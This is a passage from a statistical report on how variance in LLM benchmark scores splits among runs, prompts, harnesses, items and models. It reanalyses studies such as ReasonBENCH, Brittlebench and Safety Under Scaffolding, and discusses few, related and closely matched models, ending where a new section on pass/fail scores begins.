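A share also depends on the total that the researchers divide up. The invented benchmark has a run variance of 0.070 throughout, but run noise can make up anything from 3% to 35% of the variance:

| Variance that the study divides up | Share due to runs |
|---|---|
| Single scores of all models, under all templates | 33% |
| Single scores of one model under one template | 35% |
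| Pass scores over 200 items, all models and templates | 3% |
| The error in ranking models from one such pass | 22% |

The second row is one minus the per-task ICC. In the third row, averaging over 200 items divides the run noise by 200 but doesn't change the differences between models. The last row includes only what can change a ranking. Messing's shares, which describe the error in an average score, are closest to those in the last row.

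### ReasonBENCH: where the run noise went

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) makes two comparisons on six tasks, including code generation, scientific problems and sonnet writing. The first compares 10 reasoning strategies, such as answering directly or searching a tree of partial solutions, all with GPT-4.1 Nano. The second compares 12 models, all prompted directly. The researchers ran each configuration up to 30 times on each task's 50 to 109 questions.

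They then fitted effects to the question-level scores in a fixed order: task and system, their interaction, question difficulty, the system-by-question interaction, the repeat within each task-system pair, and the number of tokens used.

| Source | Models | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Token usage | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| All other fitted effects | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| Residual | 26.7% | 24.8% |

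In the first row, the residual of about a quarter is the run noise within each question, apart from any part attributed to token usage. The fitted effects already cover the system, the question and their pairing, so two scores from the same pairing can differ only because they come from different runs. Potatmitis and colleagues contrast the small repeat effects with a residual that no observed design factor explains, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that runs hardly matter.

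The repeat effect measures something else, a shift shared by all the questions in a pass, as in an occasion effect. Independent noise also produces a small repeat effect, because the lucky and unlucky answers in a pass never cancel exactly. With $n$ questions per task, its expected size is

$$\text{repeat share}\approx\frac{\text{residual share}}{n-1}$$

The six tasks average about 85 questions, so independent noise alone would give about 0.3% in both comparisons. The published values are two and four times as large. If the excess is real, it corresponds to shared shifts with a standard deviation of about 3 points for models and 4 points for strategies. (The expected value would be nearer 0.5% if most of the noise came from the two tasks with only 50 questions, which could explain the result for models but not the one for strategies.)

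Most configurations probably have no such shift. After 30 runs, the median 95% interval for a strategy's score was 1.70 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between passes, close to the roughly 2.5 expected from independent noise. But a few configurations had intervals more than 30 points wide after three runs. Independent pass/fail noise on 50 or more questions has a standard deviation of at most 7 points, so it would very rarely produce such wide intervals. These configurations are worth checking for crashed passes or provider faults before pooling their variance with the rest.

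Even without shared shifts, the residual is large enough to change rankings. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat the second-best in 77% of paired runs. If the scores are roughly normal, the average gap between the two strategies is 0.74 times the standard deviation of the gap in a single pair of runs. Averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 95% for these 100 questions.

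Potatmitis and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature for three strategies on three tasks. The spread between runs at temperature zero was comparable to the spread at 0.7, and in several cases wider. Two of the nine combinations are uninformative because one always scored 100% and the other always 0%. The other seven are good evidence that setting the temperature to zero does not remove run noise from multi-step procedures. The experiment does not show where the noise comes from. Possible sources include changes in batching on the provider's servers and the random choices built into some of the strategies.

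Part of the noise may come from scoring. An AI judge, o3-mini, marks answers to Humanity's Last Exam, one of the six tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that its inconsistency may contribute. On an arithmetic puzzle, replacing the model's own ratings of its partial solutions with those of a perfect evaluator narrowed the spread between runs for all three search strategies tested.

ReasonBENCH has no prompt facet, so its system effect includes any effect of prompt wording. Kishore points out that consistency between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

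The residual is similar to the run share found by Zhou and colleagues, whose median per-model ICC was .74 with a detailed prompt and .77 with a minimal one, leaving 26% and 23% of the variance for runs. But their total variance covers one model on one set of programming problems, while the total in ReasonBENCH also includes differences between tasks and between systems. If Potatmitis and colleagues removed those differences from the total, their run share would be higher.

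### One creative task, two scores

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran each of 12 models 100 times on each of 10 prompts. Every prompt asked for uses of a plastic bottle. An automated system rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also measured fluency, the number of ideas in each response.

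| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model × prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Run (within-model) | 10.56% | 33.70% |

With 100 runs per cell, this design separates run noise from the model × prompt interaction very well, but it has only one item, so it cannot isolate any effect involving items. If a model were good with plastic bottles but poor with bricks, its advantage on bottles would be counted as part of its model effect.

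The two run shares also describe different kinds of score. A response's originality score is the mean across its ideas (48 on average), which averages out much of the variation between them. Fluency is a single count per response. Three of the twelve models, GPT 5.1 and two versions of Qwen 3, account for more than 90% of the run variance in fluency, so the 33.70% run share for fluency does not describe a typical model.

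Prompts account for only 4% of the variance in fluency, but a single prompt can still have a large effect. Telling the model it is the most creative person on the planet cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20. The prompts' share is small because the models differ even more, with averages from 11 to 158 ideas.

Haase and colleagues report a 95% interval of 35.82% to 37.14% for the share of variance in originality due to the prompt. They resampled responses within each combination of model and prompt, so the interval describes only these ten prompts and twelve models. If the prompts were a random sample from a normal population, the uncertainty from having only ten of them would widen the interval to roughly 21% to 66%, even if the other components were known exactly. Anyone applying the 36% estimate to other prompts needs the wider interval.

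The reliability of a model ranking depends on the model-by-prompt interaction, not on the prompt share. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt and eleventh with one that asked for step-by-step thinking. With one prompt and unlimited runs, the generalizability coefficient for models on this task is $40.94/(40.94+12.07)$, or .77.

### Brittlebench: a prompt share that includes run noise

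In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of popular benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks, personas and paraphrases. For each model and benchmark separately, they split the variance of the pass/fail results into between-item and within-item variance, and called the within-item part prompt variance. Prompt variance makes up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

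Each model answered each version of a question only once, so the prompt variance also includes run noise. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the prompt's share of the variance as an upper bound.

The bound can be far above the true value. For a single model in the invented benchmark, the variance between items is 0.120, the template effects and their interactions add 0.010, and the run variance is 0.070. With one run per cell, the method would report

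$$\frac{0.010+0.070}{0.120+0.010+0.070}=40\%$$

The true prompt share is 5%. Brittlebench may be closer to its bound, since its alterations are much rougher than a change of template. Romanou and colleagues also assume that run noise is negligible because the decoding is nearly deterministic, and they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. But many of the models could reason at length before answering, and the ReasonBENCH results cast doubt on the assumption for long outputs. Repeating a random subset of the unaltered questions would take little extra compute and would let the researchers estimate the run variance and subtract it.

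Even a corrected share could not be used directly in a D-study, because Romanou and colleagues treat the alterations as nested within items. Their prompt variance therefore combines effects that average out over items with effects that do not, such as typos lowering a model's pass rate across all items. A reanalysis of the data could separate the two, because the same types of alteration recur in every item.

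The paper also reports that a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure has no baseline to compare it with, because closely matched models can also swap places on an unaltered rerun, and one run per cell is too few to estimate how often that happens. The rank correlations are more informative. They were about .91 after adding spaces around punctuation, but only .63 to .67 after padding the question with quotation marks or newlines.

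### Which prompts are interchangeable

A prompt component describes a set of prompts that somebody chose. If the accepted templates differ only in wording, their variance is $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$. If they may also differ in the answer format, and the two effects are independent, it becomes

$$\sigma^2_t=\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{format}}$$

Widening the set in this way raises the prompt share by definition. The models have not become any more sensitive.

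Haase and colleagues used ten prompts. Five are a baseline and four minor variations: a rewording, a formatting constraint, a change of order and a version full of misspellings. The other five apply prompting strategies, and some of these tell the model to be bold or to avoid generic ideas. Because the responses are scored for originality, these instructions come close to changing the task. The published cell means and standard deviations are enough to recompute the variance shares for the first five prompts alone and see how much the choice of prompts matters.

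| Prompts accepted | Model | Prompt | Model × prompt | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| Baseline and minor variations | 67% | 10% | 6% | 18% |

The run share rises from 11% to 18% because the total variance shrinks by about half while the run variance falls only slightly. The coefficient for ranking models with one prompt and unlimited runs rises from .77 to .92. Even in the narrower set, two of the five prompts (the rewording and the change of order) ask for "inventive" ideas, and they have the highest averages, at 3.63 and 3.59. The other three average between 3.48 and 3.51, so a researcher who accepted only those would find a prompt share close to zero.

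Romanou and colleagues accept any alteration that leaves the correct answer the same and keeps the information needed to answer the question. Their AI judge found only 5 violations in 2,400 samples of the riskiest alterations. A heavily misspelled question and a fluent paraphrase both qualify, but their effects on scores differ greatly. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change lowered each model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The most harmful paraphrase lowered it by less than 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7. The Brittlebench share therefore mostly measures tolerance of messy input. This is useful to a company whose customers type carelessly, but it gives little indication of how much scores would differ between two laboratories' carefully written prompts.

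**Changes of format.** Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of answer format in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, an early large study of benchmark noise. They tested models on the multiple-choice test MMLU in its standard form, where the model picks a letter, and in a "cloze" form, where it has to assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard form and 60.6% in the cloze form. Ten smaller models that the researchers had trained themselves did better in the cloze form, averaging 37.5%, compared with 25.9% in the standard form, which is about the level of guessing. Across 70 models, scores in the two forms correlated at .92, so format changes a ranking much less than it changes the scores.

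The "seed variance" in the same study is the variance among those ten models, which differ only in the random seed used in training. In this report's terms, each model is a separate object of measurement, so the differences between them are not run noise. The standard deviations between models, such as 0.57 points on MMLU, are useful for comparing training methods, but they do not measure how much one finished model's score will vary.

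Format effects can also come from the program that reads the answers. When Potatmitis and colleagues clarified their prompts and repaired the answer parsing at the same time, the score for direct prompting rose from 10.6% to 31.3%, while the width of the intervals hardly changed. An analyst who treated the old and new versions as two random templates would record a large prompt variance, much of which might come from faulty parsing. The wording that Messing excluded from the MMLU analysis was a similar case.

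For comparisons between models, a sensible default is to accept rewordings that keep the task, scoring criterion and answer format the same, and to treat format as a separate facet. The evaluator can then report results for each format separately or, if the claim is meant to hold across formats, count the format variance as error. Format variance also counts as error when someone compares scores from laboratories that used different formats, as does variance from typos when the claim concerns ordinary users. In every case, the published share of prompt variance needs a description of the prompts, because studies can define a prompt differently. Messing counts different agent harnesses as different prompts, so "prompt variance" can include the effect of tools.

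The choice matters just as much when the question is the object of measurement. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, counted the brands that models recommended. With five runs per question, the generalizability coefficient was .96 across 250 distinct questions but .27 across five versions of one question about gifts, with an interval from 0 to .52. A low value is what one would expect if the five versions are nearly interchangeable, since there is then little to tell apart. (These are corrected results. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier set that came partly from synthetic data, and is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.)

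### Newer studies of agents

In agent benchmarks, the harness (or scaffold) takes the place of the prompt template. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) has one of the cleanest designs, fully crossing five open-weight models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. About a quarter of the variance comes from the harness and the model × harness interaction.

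Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over the tasks in each of four domains before splitting the variance. This removed item variance from the total and left only differences between whole passes in the run component. As in the third row of the first table, averaging makes the harness share much larger and the run share much smaller than in an analysis of single scores, so their quarter of the variance is not comparable with the residual quarter in ReasonBENCH.

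The shares are also based on sums of squares, so they include some run noise. The harness and interaction terms have 20 degrees of freedom and the run term has 50, so run noise adds about $20/50=0.4$ times the run share to the harness share. If runs made up 10% of the total, for example, about 4 percentage points of the harness share would be noise. Estimating variance components from the mean squares would remove this noise.

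Most agent data are less complete. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) crossed three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, with one attempt per task for each combination. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 26.7 points, or 4 tasks out of 15. The size of this effect is very uncertain because, with a run variance of 0.070, the best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would typically differ by about 14 points by chance. The same scaffold came last for all three models, which is better evidence that scaffolds affect scores.

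Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks. Few combinations of task, model and scaffold had a second attempt, so run noise and the three-way interaction share one residual. The researchers did not estimate its size. Their statistical model works with log-odds of success, where the residual variance is always $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. The residual share then depends entirely on how large the other components are, and it cannot reveal how much of the residual further runs would remove. (The coefficients from this study, .935 to .994 for complete systems and .148 to .841 for models, again depend on the choice of object.)

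The share of variance due to the model depends on which models the researchers chose. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that the base model mattered more for research agents than the scaffold, the tool documentation or item-level factors. In the invented benchmark, by contrast, items account for eight times as much variance as models. A study that mixes weak and strong models will tend to find a large model share, so someone comparing two leading models should not rely on its estimate.

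### The studies side by side

Variance due to models can be signal or error, depending on what a study measures. In the creative task, the 40.94% due to models is signal. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models rated 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. The transcripts are the objects of measurement, so the 33.4% of variance due to models is error, which arises because some models give higher ratings than others. Each model rated a transcript once per measure, so the residual of 32.2% mixes run noise with real disagreement between models about particular transcripts.

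Each study in the table divides up a different total, so their percentages should not be ranked against one another. The last column gives the main obstacle to comparing each study with the others.

| Study | Crossed | Object | Runs per cell | Published shares | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potatmitis and colleagues, models | 12 models × questions in 6 tasks | Model | Up to 30 | Within-question run noise 26.7%, whole-pass shifts 0.6% | Total includes differences between tasks; no prompt facet |
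| Potatmitis and colleagues, strategies | 10 strategies × questions in 6 tasks | Strategy | Up to 30 | Within-question run noise 24.8%, whole-pass shifts 1.2% | Same, with only one model |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 12 models × 10 prompts | Model | 100 | Model 41%, prompt 36%, interaction 12%, run 11% | One item; each score averages many ideas |
| Haase and colleagues, fluency | 12 models × 10 prompts | Model | 100 | Model 51%, prompt 4%, interaction 11%, run 34% | One item; three models supply most of the run noise |
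| Romanou and colleagues | Items × alterations, for each model | Item | 1 | Prompt and run together: about half (most open-weight models), over a quarter (commercial) | Upper bound for prompts; no model share |
| Zhou and colleagues | Problems, for each model and prompt | Problem | 5 | Run 23–26% (median model) | Total excludes differences between models |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models × 5 harnesses | Model–harness pair | 3 | Harness and interaction about 25% | Scores averaged over tasks first |
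| Boustanifar and Mansouri | 1,946 transcripts × 7 models | Transcript | 1 | Transcript 34%, model 33%, residual 32% | Model variance is error; run noise not separable |

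## When the models are few, related or close in ability

The usual estimate of model variance treats the tested models as independent draws from a large population. AI evaluators rarely have such a sample. They often compare five to ten models, several of which may come from one developer and most of which may be close to the frontier.

### Few models

As in the one-facet model, the coefficient for scores averaged over all the conditions in the data depends on two mean squares:

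$$E\rho^2=1-\frac{MS_{\text{error}}}{MS(m)}$$

The between-model mean square $MS(m)$ has one fewer degree of freedom than the number of models. The table shows its 95% interval as a multiple of its estimate, and the resulting interval around two estimated coefficients. These intervals assume normal, independent model effects, and would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the error mean square.

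| Models | Interval for $MS(m)$ | Around a coefficient of .86 | Around a coefficient of .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 times | .61 to .98 | 0 to .94 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 times | .70 to .96 | 0 to .85 |
| 42 | 0.68 to 1.6 times | .79 to .91 | .26 to .69 |

Adding models is the only way to narrow the interval for $MS(m)$. With five models, an estimate of .50 is compatible both with a benchmark that cannot rank models at all and with one that ranks them very well.

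### A safety study with five models

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran into this problem with a very large set of responses. The study asks whether safety scores hold up when a scaffold surrounds the model. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, which test social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), the handling of harmful and harmless requests (XSTest with OR-Bench) and sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinion. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

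- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results.

The 60,112 scored responses are enough to estimate the scaffold effects precisely. Averaged over the six models, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The effects of the other two scaffolds were within the 2-point margin Gringras had fixed in advance. Part of the map-reduce effect probably comes from the measurement, because the scaffold usually leaves the answer options out of the sub-questions. In a separate experiment, switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended form moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks.

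The same data give only a very imprecise estimate of how reliably the benchmarks rank models. Gringras treated models as the objects of measurement, and scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets. The complete design kept only five models because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. The generalizability coefficient for a model's average over all 16 conditions was .251. Gringras resampled the five models 10,000 times and got an interval from 0 to .879. The formula behind the table above gives almost the same range, 0 to .91.

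| Analysis | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | .25 | 0 to .88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | .58 | 0 to .87 |
| Data before exclusions | 0 | 0 to .75 |
| REML with all six models | .37 | 0 to .89 |

The model × benchmark interaction accounts for 58.8% of the random variance in this analysis. It accounts for only 1.9% of the variance in single pass/fail outcomes, where most of the variance comes from differences within each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Gringras predicts a coefficient of .51 for a design with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. Nearly all of that gain comes from adding benchmarks, and by the same arithmetic a coefficient of .80 would take about 48 of them. The four benchmarks measure different things, so the interaction may well reflect real differences in what each model is good at. It counts as error here only because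 the composite score is meant to measure safety in general.

Most of the variance between models comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which gave safe answers 80.5% of the time, while the other four models in the complete design ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%. The variance of the five rates is about 0.0029, but without Opus it is 0.00025. The published figures imply an error variance of about 0.0021, so dropping Opus would reduce the coefficient to zero unless the error variance also fell by almost 90%. Resampling the five models leaves Opus out about a third of the time, which helps explain why every interval reaches zero. Gringras also used Opus as the main model for building the evaluation pipeline, and asks for an independent replication partly for this reason.

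Gringras concludes that the data do not support basing a deployment decision on a single composite safety score, and recommends reporting a safety rate for each benchmark and configuration. Gringras rightly does not conclude that the composite is worthless, since the interval includes values that would be very good. Similarly, the 18.4% of resamples with a coefficient above .70 should not be taken as an 18.4% chance that the true coefficient is that high. Nearly 10% of the resamples contain only one or two different models.

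### Checks for a small set of models

Leaving out one model at a time shows whether a result depends on any single model. Hung (2026) did this in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a study of which outcomes models appear to prefer. Eight models responded to 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, in five prompt formats. Three models returned too many unusable answers, which left five for the variance analysis.

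Hung found that 87.6% of the variance in the differences between models' preferences depended on the prompt format. Dropping each model in turn gave values from 78.4% to 92.5%. Hung also simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format had no effect. Estimation error alone produced an average of 27.8% in these simulations, and at most 44.2%. The simulated values are a suitable baseline because, with so few models, the expected value is above zero even when the format has no effect.

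This result holds with only five models because it concerns interactions, and the model × outcome component has $(5-1)\times(15-1)=56$ degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for a difference between models on a single outcome. Hung's coefficients for single outcomes are much less certain. The highest is .894, for keeping or losing human oversight, with an interval from about .60 to .99 if the effects are normally distributed. For four outcomes, including weight deletion, the estimated model variance was negative and Hung set it to zero. The upper end of the interval for such an outcome can still be as high as .88, so a zero is not good evidence that the models have the same preferences.

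### Related models

Models from one developer may share training data, an architecture or even weights, and related models tend to have similar scores. *PhyloLM* (2024) computed distances between models from their outputs and used them to predict benchmark scores for held-out families. The distances predicted about 48% of the variance between models. Ten models from two families therefore provide less information about models in general than ten unrelated ones.

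Several prompt configurations of one model are even more closely related. Anand's 42 systems are 14 models with three configurations each. If $\rho$ is the share of the system variance that lies between models, then $M$ models with $k$ configurations each provide approximately

$$\frac{\left[(M-1)(1+(k-1)\rho)+M(k-1)(1-\rho)\right]^2}{(M-1)(1+(k-1)\rho)^2+M(k-1)(1-\rho)^2}$$

degrees of freedom for the system variance, ignoring measurement error. On MT-Bench, where $\rho$ is .443, the 42 systems provide about 29 degrees of freedom instead of 41. On Arena-Hard, where configurations matter less and $\rho$ is .739, they provide only 19, and the interval for the mean square widens from 0.68–1.6 to about 0.58–2.1 times the estimate. On Anand's screened questions, the configurations of a model did not differ measurably, so the 36 systems tested there count as 12 models. The analysis of that set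 also includes 23 repeat samples of answers from systems already present. They add no new systems, though removing them hardly changed the single-judge ceiling (.735 instead of .746).

**Shared errors.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%. On the first leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On the second, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5.

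The evidence on model families is mixed, so a shared developer is only a rough guide to how independent two models are. Among 17 vision-language models in *Hidden Clones* (2026), the average correlation between two models' results was .67 within families and .53 across them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strong correlations among 15 small models, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers, had an average correlation of .77.

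Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how related two models are by how well their responses compress together. Pairs with more distinct responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the association was modest (an average partial correlation of −.22). Because each of the 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, treating the pairs as independent would have made the intervals too narrow, so they resampled models rather than pairs.

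Models can agree because they are correct as well as because they share errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models, by comparing the spread of their votes with the spread expected from independent votes if every package were equally likely to be relevant. But some packages are relevant and others are not, so accurate models should agree, and this method would count five perfect models as one.

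**What shared errors do to a ranking.** An error common to all models cancels, like any other item effect. The errors that matter are those shared within a family but not across families. They split the model × item variance into a family part and a part specific to each model:

$$\sigma^2_{mi}=\sigma^2_{fi}+\sigma^2_{(m:f)i}$$

The family part cancels when two relatives are compared, but not when the models come from different families. Suppose half of the 0.040 in the invented benchmark belongs to families. With 200 items and a fixed template, the smallest detectable differences are:

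| Comparison | One run per item | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 6.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Different families | 6.7 points | 4.2 points |

A G-study that ignores families estimates the model × item variance as an average over all pairs of models. With two families of five models, the estimate would be about 0.031 instead of 0.040, which would understate the error in comparisons across families. The problem shows up as residuals that correlate more strongly within families than across them.

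Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, searched five benchmarks for questions that favour some model families over others at the same overall ability. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest such effects and compared the new ranking with the old one. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs swapped places. But among cross-family pairs that had been within one point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when random halves of the same benchmarks were used. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, these pairs swapped no more often than with random halves. Models from the same family also swapped more often than with random halves, though the excess was larger across families. No family gained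 consistently across benchmarks.

To limit relatedness, Zheng and Yang used at most five checkpoints of a family from any one owner to select questions, and only one to rank models. They also used models from different owners for the two steps. In a smaller study, the evaluator can add family and family × item terms to the mixed model, or resample whole families instead of models. With only three or four families, however, the estimate of family variance will be as uncertain as the estimate of model variance in the table for few models.

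### A trained model or a training recipe

Models trained with different random seeds, as in the study by Madaan and colleagues, are separate objects of measurement. A customer using one fixed snapshot can therefore ignore the variation between them, but a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another has to count that variation as error, because the claim also covers models the method would produce if run again.

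In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), models trained once on each of four amounts of data seemed to improve steadily, with errors falling from 4.9% to 3.5%. For one of the steps, the interval for the improvement excluded zero after allowing for the choice of test items. But when the models were retrained with three new seeds, the improvement disappeared, and the average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% for all four amounts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also found that variation between training runs was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of items.

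Other retraining studies found less variation:

- In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, all from the same starting checkpoint, had a standard deviation of 1.0 point.
- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), it was about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated the whole pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter model. The method's effect kept its direction for every category of downstream task, but on a grammar test it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds.

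The amount of run-to-run noise also depends on the measure. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more between seeds than MMLU scores did.

Seeds add $2\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}/n_{\text{seed}}$ to the error variance of a difference between two recipes, where $n_{\text{seed}}$ is the number of training runs per recipe. With a seed standard deviation of 1 point and one run each, the detectable difference cannot fall below 2.8 points, however long the benchmark is. Three runs each lower that limit to 1.6 points. But when the standard deviation is estimated from only three seeds, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

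### Models close in ability

Suppose a new generation of models is much closer in ability, so that the model variance in the invented benchmark falls from 0.0100 to 0.0004 while the measurement error stays the same.

| | Widely spread models | Close models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores | 10 points | 2 points |
| $E\rho^2$, one pass over 200 items | .86 | .20 |
| Detectable difference | 11.0 points | 11.0 points |
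| Pairs that truly differ by more than 11 points | 44% | about 1 in 10,000 |

As in the reliability paradox, the coefficient falls although the measurements are no less precise. Measurement theorists call this *restriction of range*.

Adding weak models hides the problem. If five close models share a leaderboard with five others that average 20 points lower, the coefficient for all ten is about .88, though it is still .20 within the top five. An evaluator should therefore compute the coefficient for the group in which the choice will be made, and report the detectable difference next to it. The two are related by

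$$\frac{\text{MDD}}{\sigma_m}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{2(1-E\rho^2)}{E\rho^2}}$$

Even at a coefficient of .80, the detectable difference is 1.4 times the standard deviation of the models' true scores. Only about a third of model pairs would have true scores further apart than that.

Anand repeated the analysis with only ten current frontier models to test how range affects judged benchmarks. The table gives the share of score variance due to differences between systems.

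| Questions | All systems | Frontier systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Screened set | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |

Anand describes the system variance as "falling to 1.9–4.2%" on three of the four sets. The 4.2% must belong to AlpacaEval 2, where the share was already about 4.1%, so only two of the three sets show a fall. The larger fall is on the questions that Anand selected because systems scored differently on them, so questions that separate old models from new ones may not separate the new ones from each other. Arena-Hard kept most of its system variance, though its figures are again the least certain.

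Pairwise judging also distinguished systems less well when their range was narrower. When Anand dropped the 2023 models, the system share fell from 35.7% to between 17.5% and 19.8%, though the single-judge ceiling remained high, at .954 to .974. With ordinary scoring, neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on the five-point scale, and one judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

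In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) widened the range of models. They applied ten tests of gender bias to ten frontier models, then most of those tests to six older or smaller models. They estimated each test's reliability by correlating the models' scores on one half of the items with their scores on the other half and adjusting the result to the full test length. Including the weaker models raised reliability from .39 to .71 for Marked Personas and from .11 to .22 for BiasLab. On BBQ, where the frontier models nearly always gave neutral answers, differences between models accounted for 10.8% of the variance with the weaker models included, up from 0.5%.

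These results fit restriction of range, but they are weak evidence on their own. The interval for the initial .39 ran from −.20 to .97, and Guey and colleagues did not run their two most reliable tests on the weaker models. Another test, BiasAsker, also had a reliability of .39, but almost all of it came from one unusual model. Restriction of range also cannot explain everything in the study. Even among the six weaker models, the tests disagreed about which was the most biased, probably because they measure different kinds of bias.

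More items can raise the reliability of a test for close models. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking the ten frontier models with a reliability of .80 would take about 248 items for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab, but these figures are rough because the intervals are wide. More items alone would not be enough in the invented example, where the model × template variance of 0.0010 is larger than the model variance of 0.0004. Reaching a coefficient of .80 there would take about 2,000 items divided among 25 templates, with one run per item. The detectable difference for that design is 2.7 points.

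### Comparing a fixed set of models

An evaluator choosing among five named models may not regard them as a sample from a larger population. The evaluator can then treat the models as fixed rather than random and report the difference between each pair with its standard error. Kishore also recommends treating models as fixed when a specific set of them act as raters. Wang reports the difference and standard error for every pair and computes no reliability coefficient.

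This objection is correct for choosing a model. The difference between two named models is meaningful whether or not they are typical, related or close in ability. Estimating the error separately for each pair also accounts for family effects. Wang gives the example of two similar models and a very different baseline. The difference between the similar models has a much smaller error than the difference between either of them and the baseline, so no single error bar per model can be right for both comparisons.

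A coefficient is still useful for other purposes. A benchmark developer who wants to know whether a test will separate future models needs an estimate of how much such models differ. A researcher who correlates benchmark scores with model size needs to know how much measurement error weakens the correlation, which depends on the coefficient for the models in the study.

Treating the models as fixed also does not solve the problem of having few templates. An estimate of how the difference between two models varies across five templates has only four degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.78. Pooling the model × template variance over ten models gives 36 degrees of freedom and lowers the multiplier to 2.03, but it assumes that templates affect all models to a similar degree.

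Comparing many pairs of models can also produce false differences. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. The evaluator should choose the important comparisons in advance or test every pair at a stricter threshold.

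## Pass/fail scores and models with unequal noise

The standard variance-components model assumes that run-to-run variance is the same for all models and items. Pass/fail scores don't satisfy this assumption because their variance depends on the pass rate. If a model passes an item with probability $p$, the variance of a single run is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an item the model passes half the time, 0.09 for one it passes 90% of the time, and zero for one it always passes or always fails. A model's ability therefore affects its noise as well as its score.

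### Splitting the variance of a pass/fail score

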